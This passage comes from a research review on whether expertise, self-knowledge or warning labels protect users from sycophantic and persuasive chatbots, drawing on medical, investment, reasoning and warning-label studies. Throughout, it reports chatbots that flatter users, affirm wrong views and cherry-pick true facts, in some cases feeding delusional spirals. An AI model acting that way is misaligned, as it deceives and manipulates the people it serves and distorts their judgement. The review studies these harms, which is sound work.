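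The result weakly favours expertise. The difference in movement was 0.44, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.85 before the correction, but it was not significant after the correction, and the analysis was exploratory. The other measures of changed decisions also favoured expertise, but they add little independent support because the researchers calculated them from the same rankings and ratings. Even if the estimates are accurate, they suggest that the more expert group moved about two-thirds as far as the less expert group, so expertise reduced the chatbot's influence without removing it.

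### What self-rated expertise might stand for

People who call themselves advanced investors may know more about investing and might see, for instance, that a high share price relative to earnings weakens the chatbot's case. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Yeo and colleagues in which people who knew less about a topic were more susceptible to chatbots' deceptive arguments. But Rahman and colleagues did not test anyone's knowledge of investing, so some who called themselves advanced may have been mistaken.

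Experienced investors may also hold firmer views. If they had already decided to favor steady companies over fast-growing ones, an argument for growth would move them less, even if they could find no fault in it. This could also explain why they gained less confidence, since people who start out sure have less room to become more confident. Participants rated their confidence in their first ranking, so researchers could partly test this by comparing experienced and inexperienced investors who began equally confident.

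A third possibility is that people who call themselves experts dislike taking advice from anyone. The ratings are some evidence against this. The more expert group trusted the chatbot more on moral grounds and thought its ranking about as correct as the less expert group did (5.39 against 5.41 out of 7), so they don't seem to have been hostile to it. But they could have thought well of the chatbot and still preferred their own decisions.

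Because every ranking was defensible, the experiment can't show whether the more expert group was right to resist. To distinguish knowledge from stubbornness, researchers would need to give participants advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

One part of the experiment resembles flattery. By chance, 35 participants had chosen the chatbot's ranking before talking to it, and it had instructions to affirm their choice. They could not move closer to its ranking, but they could become more confident. Across the whole sample, people who started closer to the chatbot's ranking gained more confidence (r = −0.25 between distance and gain). The chatbot's agreement may have made people more confident, but its disagreement may also have made others less confident. Testing whether expertise protects against the effect of agreement would require comparing experts and novices among the 35 participants,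 which is too few people for that comparison.

### Doctors who seemed to ignore wrong advice

Medical experiments do include wrong advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to judge from photographs whether moles were melanoma, a skin cancer. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them. When a language model explained the AI's verdict, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points if the verdict was right but fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. Without an explanation, wrong verdicts lowered accuracy by 14.6 points.

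The team also asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin condition in each photograph, a harder task. AI help raised their accuracy by 21.5 points overall, while wrong suggestions changed it by about two points at most. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls this expertise a "firewall".

However, the physicians' accuracy could not have fallen much. Without the AI, the first condition they named was correct in only 11.5% of cases. If the cases where the AI erred were about as hard as the rest, even a physician who followed every wrong suggestion would have lost 11.5 percentage points. The lay participants started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

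Xu and colleagues compared 320 medical students with physicians on the same task. They called a participant deferential if that person was right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was an estimated 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0).

This measure confuses deference with difficulty. A physician who ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5% of the time will miss two cases in a row 78% of the time:

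chance of missing both = (1 − 0.115) × (1 − 0.115) = 0.78

If those are the two cases where the AI was wrong, the physician may count as deferential without having deferred to the AI. Students could therefore look more deferential than physicians just because they know less about skin disease. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* highlights that the most deferential users did worst on their own, but this finding has the same problem. A clearer measure would be how often people started with the right answer and gave it up after wrong advice.

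The share of deferential physicians was also 19 points higher when physicians saw the AI's suggestion and a language model's explanation before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This may help against an AI that disagrees with them, but it could backfire with a sycophantic chatbot, which might simply agree with the diagnosis if the doctor shares it.

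### Doctors who followed wrong advice

In other experiments, wrong advice affected trained people much more. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

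Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top choice was the correct diagnosis in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

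The 14-point difference averages over cases with and without errors. If physicians did equally well on the three cases where both groups got sound recommendations, the difference on the other three must have been twice as large:

14 = ½ × 0 + ½ × difference on the flawed cases

difference on the flawed cases = 28 points

This still doesn't measure how far the errors misled anyone, because the trial had no group without ChatGPT. Sound recommendations may account for some of the difference by raising scores, just as criticism may explain part of Cheng and colleagues' results. If the physicians would have scored 73% on their own, the flawed recommendations didn't lower their scores. The trial shows that the course did not make physicians immune, but without an untrained group it can't show whether the course helped.

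*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a study in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their baseline. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

The clearest comparison of people with different levels of experience comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

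| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still misread most of the mammograms. The three groups had only 27 radiologists in total, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The suggestions also came without a conversation, and a chatbot that gives reasons for its suggestions might have more or less influence.

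The problem persists with more recent chatbots. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, in which half the cases again contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9) than physicians who saw only the recommendations, so medical knowledge and AI training were not enough for physicians to do as well without this help.

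### Resistance and discernment in experts

Experts also reject good advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that people often override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts, including physicians, do so most. This may seem to contradict the evidence that physicians follow wrong advice, but the same person can do both. One way to measure discernment is:

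discernment = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

A doctor who accepts 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice scores 30 points, the difference between the two rates, as does a doctor who accepts 50% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. The second doctor is far more resistant to advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. An experiment that offered both doctors only wrong advice would make the second look like the better judge.

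By this standard, the results for radiologists are better evidence that expertise protects people than the results for investors. The very experienced radiologists did as well as the others when the suggestions were right and better when the suggestions were wrong, as we would expect if they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

How far this applies to flattery depends on what the chatbot flatters. In the medical experiments, the advice did not depend on what the doctor already thought, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would endorse the doctor's diagnosis even if it was wrong. A doctor who has just made a wrong diagnosis may be no more able to notice the error than the novice programmers were. So on factual questions, expertise may protect people mainly by making them wrong less often, since a sycophantic chatbot does little harm when it agrees with a correct diagnosis.

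Expertise could help more directly when a chatbot praises someone's work. An experienced novelist can judge a chapter without the chatbot's opinion and may notice that the praise is excessive. But people find it hard to judge their own work impartially, and none of the medical or investment experiments involved praise. In a quarrel, it is unclear what expertise would help. Maria knows her side of the quarrel with her sister better than anyone else does, but that doesn't make her better at judging whether a chatbot is being fair to both of them.

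### Overconfidence and telling right answers from wrong ones

Someone who lacks expertise could still be protected by knowing the limits of their knowledge. This is metacognitive skill, which is how well a person's confidence tracks whether they are right. Its two parts are easy to confuse: whether a person is too confident on average, and whether they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

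Suppose Kofi and Lin answer the same four yes-or-no questions and say how confident they are in each answer. Both get the first two right and the last two wrong.

| Question | Result | Kofi's confidence | Lin's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | Right | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | Wrong | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | Wrong | 50% | 75% |
| Average | 50% right | 50% | 85% |

Kofi isn't overconfident, since his average confidence matches his accuracy. He is also well calibrated as *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) defines it, because he is right half the time when he is 50% confident. But he can't tell from his confidence which answers are wrong. Lin is overconfident by 35 points, yet she is more confident in both of her right answers than in either of her wrong ones.

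Researchers often measure this second ability with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Kofi scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Lin scores a perfect 1.0.

Suppose a chatbot contradicts all four answers, wrongly on questions 1 and 2 and correctly on questions 3 and 4. If Lin keeps the two answers she is surest of and accepts the chatbot's answers to the others, she gets everything right. Kofi has no basis for choosing between his answers and the chatbot's, so he can expect to get only two right. But Lin benefits only if she acts on the differences in her confidence. If she rejects advice whenever she feels more than 70% sure, she will reject all of it and also get only two right.

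A sycophantic chatbot would agree with all four answers. Lin could still use her lower confidence in questions 3 and 4 to decide what to check elsewhere, while Kofi would have to check everything. Lin's advantage would shrink if the chatbot's agreement made her equally certain of all four answers. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots make people more certain of their views.

Koch also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after they stopped using it. People may therefore have less metacognitive skill when using a chatbot than when tested without one.

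### AI literacy and self-assessment

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), later published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues measured both parts of metacognitive skill in people using ChatGPT. In the first experiment, 246 Americans solved 20 reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once on each problem, and after each answer they rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

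Participants got 12.98 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.50 right. They were only slightly better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (average AUC 0.62). Their confidence averaged 82.5 when they were right and 77.0 when they were wrong.

A second experiment with 452 people produced the same pattern. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the researchers promised participants extra money for judging their performance accurately. The overestimates therefore probably did not come from a lack of effort or from politeness about the chatbot's usefulness.

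Much of the error may come from overestimating the chatbot. In the first experiment, participants thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 problems, but it averaged 13.65. They seem to have overestimated themselves too, though by less. They thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without ChatGPT, while people without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.45. People who rely on a chatbot need to know its weaknesses as well as their own.

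People who know more about AI might judge this better, so Fernandes and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about their AI literacy. The table shows how two parts of the questionnaire correlated with the other measures.

| Correlation with | Technical understanding of AI | Critical appraisal of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating one's score | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Average confidence | 0.13 | 0.25 |
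| Number of problems solved | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Telling right answers from wrong (AUC) | −0.10 | 0.03 |

People who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was weak (0.21) and explains only about 4% of the differences in overestimation. Those who said they were better at appraising AI critically were more confident, but they solved no more problems and were no better at telling which of their answers were right. With about 245 people, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so a small benefit of AI literacy remains possible.

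The questionnaire asks participants to rate their own knowledge of AI, and a test of actual knowledge might give different results. Participants also filled it in after solving the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have rated their AI literacy higher for that reason. This would produce the same correlation even if AI literacy had no effect on self-assessment.

People don't always overestimate themselves after using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their score on a final six-question test. Every group's average prediction was too low, by 0.93 questions among those without AI and by 0.53 among those who had AI without any added feedback or incentive. Participants were also better than those of Fernandes and colleagues at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures this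 ability, was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers could calculate an AUC only for people with at least one right and one wrong answer, which left out about 300 of the 704.

Both experiments measured how well people judged their own answers, not whether they resisted flattery or persuasion. To test whether the two are related, researchers could first measure each person's AUC without a chatbot. They could then randomly assign people to a chatbot that agrees with their answers or to a neutral one, and see whether the agreeing chatbot raises confidence in wrong answers less among people with a high AUC than among those with a low one.

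### People who overrate themselves take less advice

Overconfidence could even make people harder to influence. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logical reasoning problems and showed them an AI's advice. Those who had overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than others did. They missed out on good advice and did worse with the AI than they could have. People who underestimated themselves used the advice more appropriately and performed better.

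People with large bias blind spots also gave less weight to another person's guesses. Discounting advice would help both groups if the advice were usually wrong.

Overrating themselves probably wouldn't protect people from flattery, because a chatbot that agrees with them gives them nothing to reject. If anything, the praise would seem more accurate to them than to people who doubt themselves. The experiment can't confirm this, because the AI gave its own answers instead of endorsing the participants'.

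Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 people who use AI at work. Those who were more confident in their own abilities said they put more effort into evaluating the AI's output, while those who trusted the AI more said they put in less. These self-reports don't show that confident workers caught more mistakes. Some of their confidence may also have been justified, whereas He and colleagues studied people who overestimated their own performance.

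He and colleagues also tested whether correcting people's self-assessment would improve their use of advice. After a first round of problems, some participants received a tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. The tutorial made their self-assessments more accurate. Those who had overrated themselves then used the AI's advice somewhat more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves used it significantly less appropriately and performed worse. He and colleagues suspect that learning they were better than they had thought led these people to believe they were better than the AI.

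## What happens when users are warned

He et al. needed a tutorial to change how people saw their own abilities. A warning is much easier to deliver, because a developer can display one above every conversation. Researchers have found good evidence that warnings make people trust a flattering chatbot less, but little evidence that they make people less willing to accept its verdict on a particular quarrel or plan.

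### Four versions of the same chat

In their trial of warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with the supportive version of GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues had used. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but the team randomly assigned them to one of four displays:

- no banner
- a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
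- the same warning, plus a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being

The banner stayed above the chat for all eight turns. The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the team measured. The two sycophancy warnings lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot (d = −0.18 for the shorter and −0.16 for the longer), their trust in its performance (−0.11 for both) and how objective they thought it was (−0.11 for both). People who saw these warnings were also less inclined to use the chatbot again. These effects are all small, and some only just reached significance. Neither warning changed how much people felt understood, validated and cared for by the chatbot.

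The next table shows how each banner changed people's judgement of the conflict, compared with no banner. Effect sizes are standardised, with 95% intervals in brackets. A banner protects people if it lowers the first measure or raises the second.

| Banner | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
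| Sycophancy and its harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of the six effects is statistically significant.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Before the trial, the team chose 0.15 as the smallest effect it would consider meaningful. It would conclude that a banner did not help only if the entire interval fell short of 0.15.

By that rule, the trial shows that the plain AI banner, whose interval ends at 0.14, and the longest warning, whose interval ends at 0.09, do not meaningfully increase willingness to repair. The interval for the shorter sycophancy warning extends to 0.17, so the trial doesn't settle whether that warning helps. For participants' sense of being in the right, the intervals for both sycophancy warnings include reductions larger than 0.15. The plain banner's interval ends at 0.15 after rounding, which is too close to the cutoff to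 judge.

Whether 0.15 is a sensible threshold depends on how much influence there was to remove. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, the published intervals imply that answers had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for feeling in the right and 1.9 for willingness to repair. The differences between support and criticism were therefore about 0.63 and 0.26 as standardised effects. Dividing the results for the warnings by these figures gives a rough idea of how much of the difference a warning could undo:

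- **Feeling in the right.** The best estimate for the longest warning is about a seventh of the difference (0.09 ÷ 0.63), and the most favourable end of its interval is about a third (0.20 ÷ 0.63).
- **Willingness to repair.** The threshold itself is more than half of the difference (0.15 ÷ 0.26). A warning could undo half of it and still count as ineffective.

These fractions are based on the difference between the effects of support and criticism, and nobody knows how much of that difference came from the support. If most of it came from the criticism, the warnings could be undoing a larger share of the flattery's effect than the fractions suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues can't settle this either, because everyone in their trial talked to the supportive chatbot.

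The team concludes that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influences them. The results for willingness to repair fit this conclusion well, but those for feeling in the right fit it less well. The longest warning lowered perceived objectivity and feeling in the right by nearly the same amount, 0.11 and 0.09. Only one of these drops is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that they differ. A small effect on both would also explain the results.

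### Warnings about politics and biased writing assistants

Warnings also seem to do little about overconfidence. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. Inoculation means teaching people to recognise and answer a manipulation technique before they meet it. A label can help people recognise the technique, but it doesn't give them practice in answering it.

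Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied biased writing assistants like the one in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the assistant's influence on their views. Like most results on AI labels, this one is about persuasion, not flattery.

### Labels on persuasive messages

Policymakers increasingly call for labels on AI-generated content, but few researchers had measured whether labels make the content less persuasive, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025). The brief draws on an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). More than 1,500 people read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes or importing medicines. The researchers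 told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label.

The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it. Yet the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. This held across levels of education, knowledge of the policy and experience with AI. Gallegos and colleagues still expect labels to make AI content more transparent, which may be worthwhile even if they don't make people harder to persuade.

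A conversation gives people more time to act on what they know about the source. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an experiment with 5,198 people. The chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. It presented itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, while a third group watched an unrelated video.

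Compared with the video, the two versions of the chatbot together raised support for such policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.21 points five weeks later. The immediate difference between the versions was 0.00, with a margin of error of about 0.06, so disclosing that the chatbot was an AI probably removed no more than a fifth of its effect. This null result is much firmer than the one for sycophancy warnings. However, some people may have guessed that the supposed human was a chatbot, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of disclosure.

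Even a specific warning that people believe may not stop them from being influenced. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), participants watched a fake video and then judged whether the person in it was guilty. Most relied on the video despite being explicitly warned that it was fake, including some who said they believed the warning. The researchers can't rule out that the framing of the task contributed, since participants may have thought they were supposed to answer from the video.

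Flattery may be harder to warn people about than any of these. Noticing that a message is meant to change their mind can remind someone of the label when they read an argument for a policy they oppose, but a user whose chatbot agrees with them gets no such reminder.

### Why people may not act on a warning

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons why their warnings did not do more. One is that warnings may affect people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. This resembles Chan and Sengupta's account of insincere flattery from a shop, and it fits the finding that people who were warned felt just as understood. But the trial did not test whether feeling understood is what changes people's judgement of a conflict.

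People may also accept the warning but think it applies to others, as the third-person effect would predict. Sagarin and colleagues had more success helping students resist deceptive advertisements when they showed the students that they had been fooled themselves. The chatbot trial did not measure how susceptible participants considered themselves, so we don't know whether the warnings changed that belief. It shows what happens when people think less of the chatbot, but not when they think less of their own resistance.

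Lastly, a warning may give people a false sense that they understand the system, and this could make them rely on it more.

The banner's wording may also be a problem. It warns that the chatbot may agree with users "even when you are wrong", but most people in a quarrel don't think they are wrong. Someone who is sure they are right can believe the banner and still conclude that the chatbot agrees with them this time because they are right. Sycophancy blindness would lead users to the same conclusion.

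Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, cite studies in which some users who detected sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even welcomed it. They also mention Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed delusions over long conversations with chatbots and continued to spiral even after they came to suspect that the chatbot was being sycophantic.

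All these explanations depend on some weakness in the user, such as vanity or inattention. Chandra and colleagues asked whether a user without such a weakness would be safe.

### A perfect reasoner who suspects flattery

Their imaginary user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who changes their beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what they assume about its source. She wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

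1. The user states a view. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot privately obtains two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it gives whatever reply best supports the view she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

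The chatbot's rate of sycophancy is labeled π. The chatbot supports whatever the user said last, without favoring any particular belief. That support makes the user more likely to repeat the claim, which the chatbot then supports again.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point. They compared a naive user, who believes the chatbot always picks its facts at random, with an informed one. The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and estimates from the chatbot's behaviour how often it is sycophantic.

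They also compared a chatbot that invents facts when it has none to support the user with one that reports only true facts but selects which ones to report.

| Chatbot | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent facts | Spirals become more common as π rises, reaching 50% when π is 1 | Spirals are much rarer, but more common than with an impartial chatbot when π is 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Selects true facts | Spirals are less common, but still increase with π | Spirals are rarer still than for a naive user, but increase with π |

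Knowing about sycophancy helped the informed user a great deal. It helped most against the chatbots that flattered most, because she soon noticed that their replies followed whatever she said. Once π reached 0.6, her risk from the inventing chatbot fell again. The chatbot that selected true facts misled her more often than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues think selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions do.

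The paper's conclusion that informed users remain vulnerable is correct, but a short calculation shows how rarely they can go badly wrong. Consider the odds the informed user gives to the false answer over the true one. They start at 1. If her picture of the chatbot is right, these odds still average 1 after every round, taken across all the rates of sycophancy she considered possible. A quantity that is never negative and always averages 1 in this way can't often become large:

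chance that the odds ever reach 99 ≤ 1 ÷ 99, or about 1%

Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to 99% confidence, so on average no more than about one informed user in a hundred can ever spiral, although the risk can be higher at particular values of π. The same limit applies to someone who gets all their evidence from an honest source and knows it. The limit is much looser for less extreme errors. Being 80% sure of the false answer takes odds of only 4 to 1, so up to one user in four could reach that point.

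Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks matter at this scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. The informed user in their model knows the chatbot's exact method, remembers every reply and never miscalculates. No banner could teach all that, so a real user who has read one sentence about sycophancy could do much worse.

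### Evidence that fits whatever the user already thinks

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who does not suspect the chatbot of sycophancy. She is considering several explanations and tells the chatbot which one she favours. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the world as it is. The sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example from the world as it would be if her explanation were true, and she treats that example as ordinary evidence.

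Batista and Griffiths prove that the chatbot then brings users no closer to the truth on average:

average belief in an explanation after the reply = belief in it before the reply

This happens because the chatbot's examples follow the user's own expectations. Averaged over the explanations she might have named, the examples match the mix she expected exactly, so they give her no reason to change her beliefs on average. But any one user keeps seeing examples that fit the explanation she named, and becomes surer of it. If 30 of 100 users start out favouring the true explanation, about 30 will still favour it after a long conversation, and nearly all 100 will be more certain.

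Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, received another sequence from it and guessed again, for three rounds.

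The chatbot was GPT-5.1 with different instructions for each of five groups. One group got sequences that fitted the person's guess, another got sequences that contradicted the guess but followed the real rule, and a third got random even numbers from a fixed list. For the fourth group the chatbot behaved normally, and for the fifth it had instructions to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent.

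| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Validated people enthusiastically | 11.8% | not reported |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Behaved normally | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random even numbers, yet became slightly more confident. The difference in discovery is clearly significant, but the comparison between the ordinary chatbot and the one that gave evidence against people's guesses reached significance only in a one-sided test (p = 0.043). About a tenth of participants never gave a final guess, and more people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random group than in the others, which could have somewhat exaggerated that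 group's advantage.

The results for the enthusiastic chatbot bear on how to word a warning. People it praised were no less likely to find the rule than people who used the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples seems to have held them back. Learning to distrust compliments would not have helped, and neither would fact-checking, because an example such as 8, 10, 12 does fit the rule.

Batista and Griffiths did not warn anyone, so we don't know how many people a warning would have helped. In principle, a participant who knew how the chatbot chose its sequences could have worked around it by stating a guess they didn't believe and checking which sequence it returned. They would have needed to know this tactic as well as what to distrust.

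### A user who ignores the compliments

Someone can discount flattery and still be misled. Suppose Maria, who quarrelled with her sister, has read a warning and decides to ignore every compliment from the chatbot. She relies only on the facts it mentions about the quarrel, all of which are true. She starts out 50% sure that she was in the right, but tells the chatbot throughout that she was.

In each round, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the chatbot chooses between two relevant facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of favouring Maria if she was in the right and a 40% chance if she was in the wrong. The chatbot mentions a fact in her favour whenever it has one.

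Suppose she was actually in the wrong. The chatbot has nothing in her favour only when both facts go against her, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). In 25 rounds she can expect to hear 16 facts in her favour and 9 against. If she takes them for a fair sample, each favourable fact multiplies her odds of being right by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each unfavourable fact divides them by 1.5:

odds = 1.5¹⁶ ÷ 1.5⁹ = 1.5⁷ = 17.1

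She ends up 94% sure that she was right, without having believed a single compliment.

Now suppose she knows how the chatbot selects its facts. It can find something in her favour 84% of the time if she was right (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) and 64% of the time if she was wrong (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). A favourable fact therefore means little. An unfavourable one means a lot, because the chatbot mentions it only when it has nothing better:

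odds = (0.84 ÷ 0.64)¹⁶ × (0.16 ÷ 0.36)⁹ = 0.05

After seeing the same 25 facts, she is now only 5% sure. The table also includes an intermediate case, where she thinks the chatbot selects facts in half of its replies and picks them at random in the rest.

| What Maria assumes about the facts | How sure she ends up that she was right |
|---|---|
| They are a fair sample | 94% |
| The chatbot selects them half the time | 59% |
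| The chatbot always selects them in her favour | 5% |

In the middle row, Maria suspects the right kind of bias but underestimates it, and still thinks she was probably right. Conlon and Schwardmann describe this problem, in which people correct for the bias they expect but are still influenced by the rest. The banners in the trial warned that the chatbot "may" agree with people, but didn't tell users how much to correct for this or that the correction should apply to true facts as well as praise.

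Even the last row is too optimistic for a real quarrel. The chatbot has only the facts Maria chose to tell it, and it then selects from those. Knowing everything about the chatbot would not correct for what she left out.

### Assumptions a critic would reject

The user in these models gets all her evidence from the chatbot. She can't call a friend, read a book or ask the chatbot for the best case against her view. Real people do these things, and any of them could break the loop. The loop also needs time to build up, and the simulations by Chandra and colleagues run for 100 rounds, far more than most conversations about a single question last.

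Stubborn people could resist chatbots better than the ideal reasoner in Chandra and colleagues' model, although they would also learn less. An ideal reasoner is the best at learning from evidence, but if it thinks a chatbot might be informative, it must sometimes be misled. Someone who ignores chatbots will never spiral. This casts doubt on the paper's description of the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how robust we can expect people to be.

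Real chatbots may also be more informative than the ones in these models. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment left people more accurate as well as more confident, so their greater confidence may have been partly justified. Naveed and Fain's study found no clear effect on opinions, but this is weaker evidence against the models because participants had at most seven turns on each topic, which is little time for a feedback loop to develop.

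Other assumptions make the models too optimistic. The users in them want only the truth and don't care what it is, but Maria would probably prefer to have been right. These users also know how strongly each fact bears on the question, which nobody knows in a family quarrel. Batista and Griffiths' proof requires a user who takes every example at face value, so it applies to people who have not read a warning or have forgotten it.

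The models are therefore most useful for showing how warnings can fail in principle. A warned user can be misled without wishful thinking, and a chatbot can mislead without making false statements or giving praise. The models don't measure how often this happens to real people.

### Laws that rely on disclosure

Ibrahim and colleagues cite two American measures as examples of the growing interest in warnings, particularly for minors. One is California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, which the governor signed in October 2025. As signed, it requires operators to clearly tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake it for one. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that the chatbot is not human and to take a break.

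This notice is close to the plain AI banner in the trial, which changed neither people's opinion of the chatbot nor its influence on them. But the trial is a poor test of the law's main purpose. Its participants were adults who had come to talk to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the banner. A lonely teenager who has begun to think of a companion chatbot as a person might respond differently, and a reminder to take a break could help by ending the conversation even if it changed no beliefs. The trial does suggest that such a notice will not protect people who already know they are talking to a machine and like its responses.

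The other measure is New York's Senate Bill S9051B, from the 2025–2026 session. According to its title, it would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. Such a ban restricts what the chatbot may do, so it does not depend on users noticing a warning, believing it and knowing how much to discount what the chatbot says. Chandra and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both recommend addressing the chatbot's behaviour too. A ban's effectiveness against sycophancy would depend on whether regulators can define sycophancy, and experts still disagree about where helpful support ends and flattery begins.

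## What lessons and practice change

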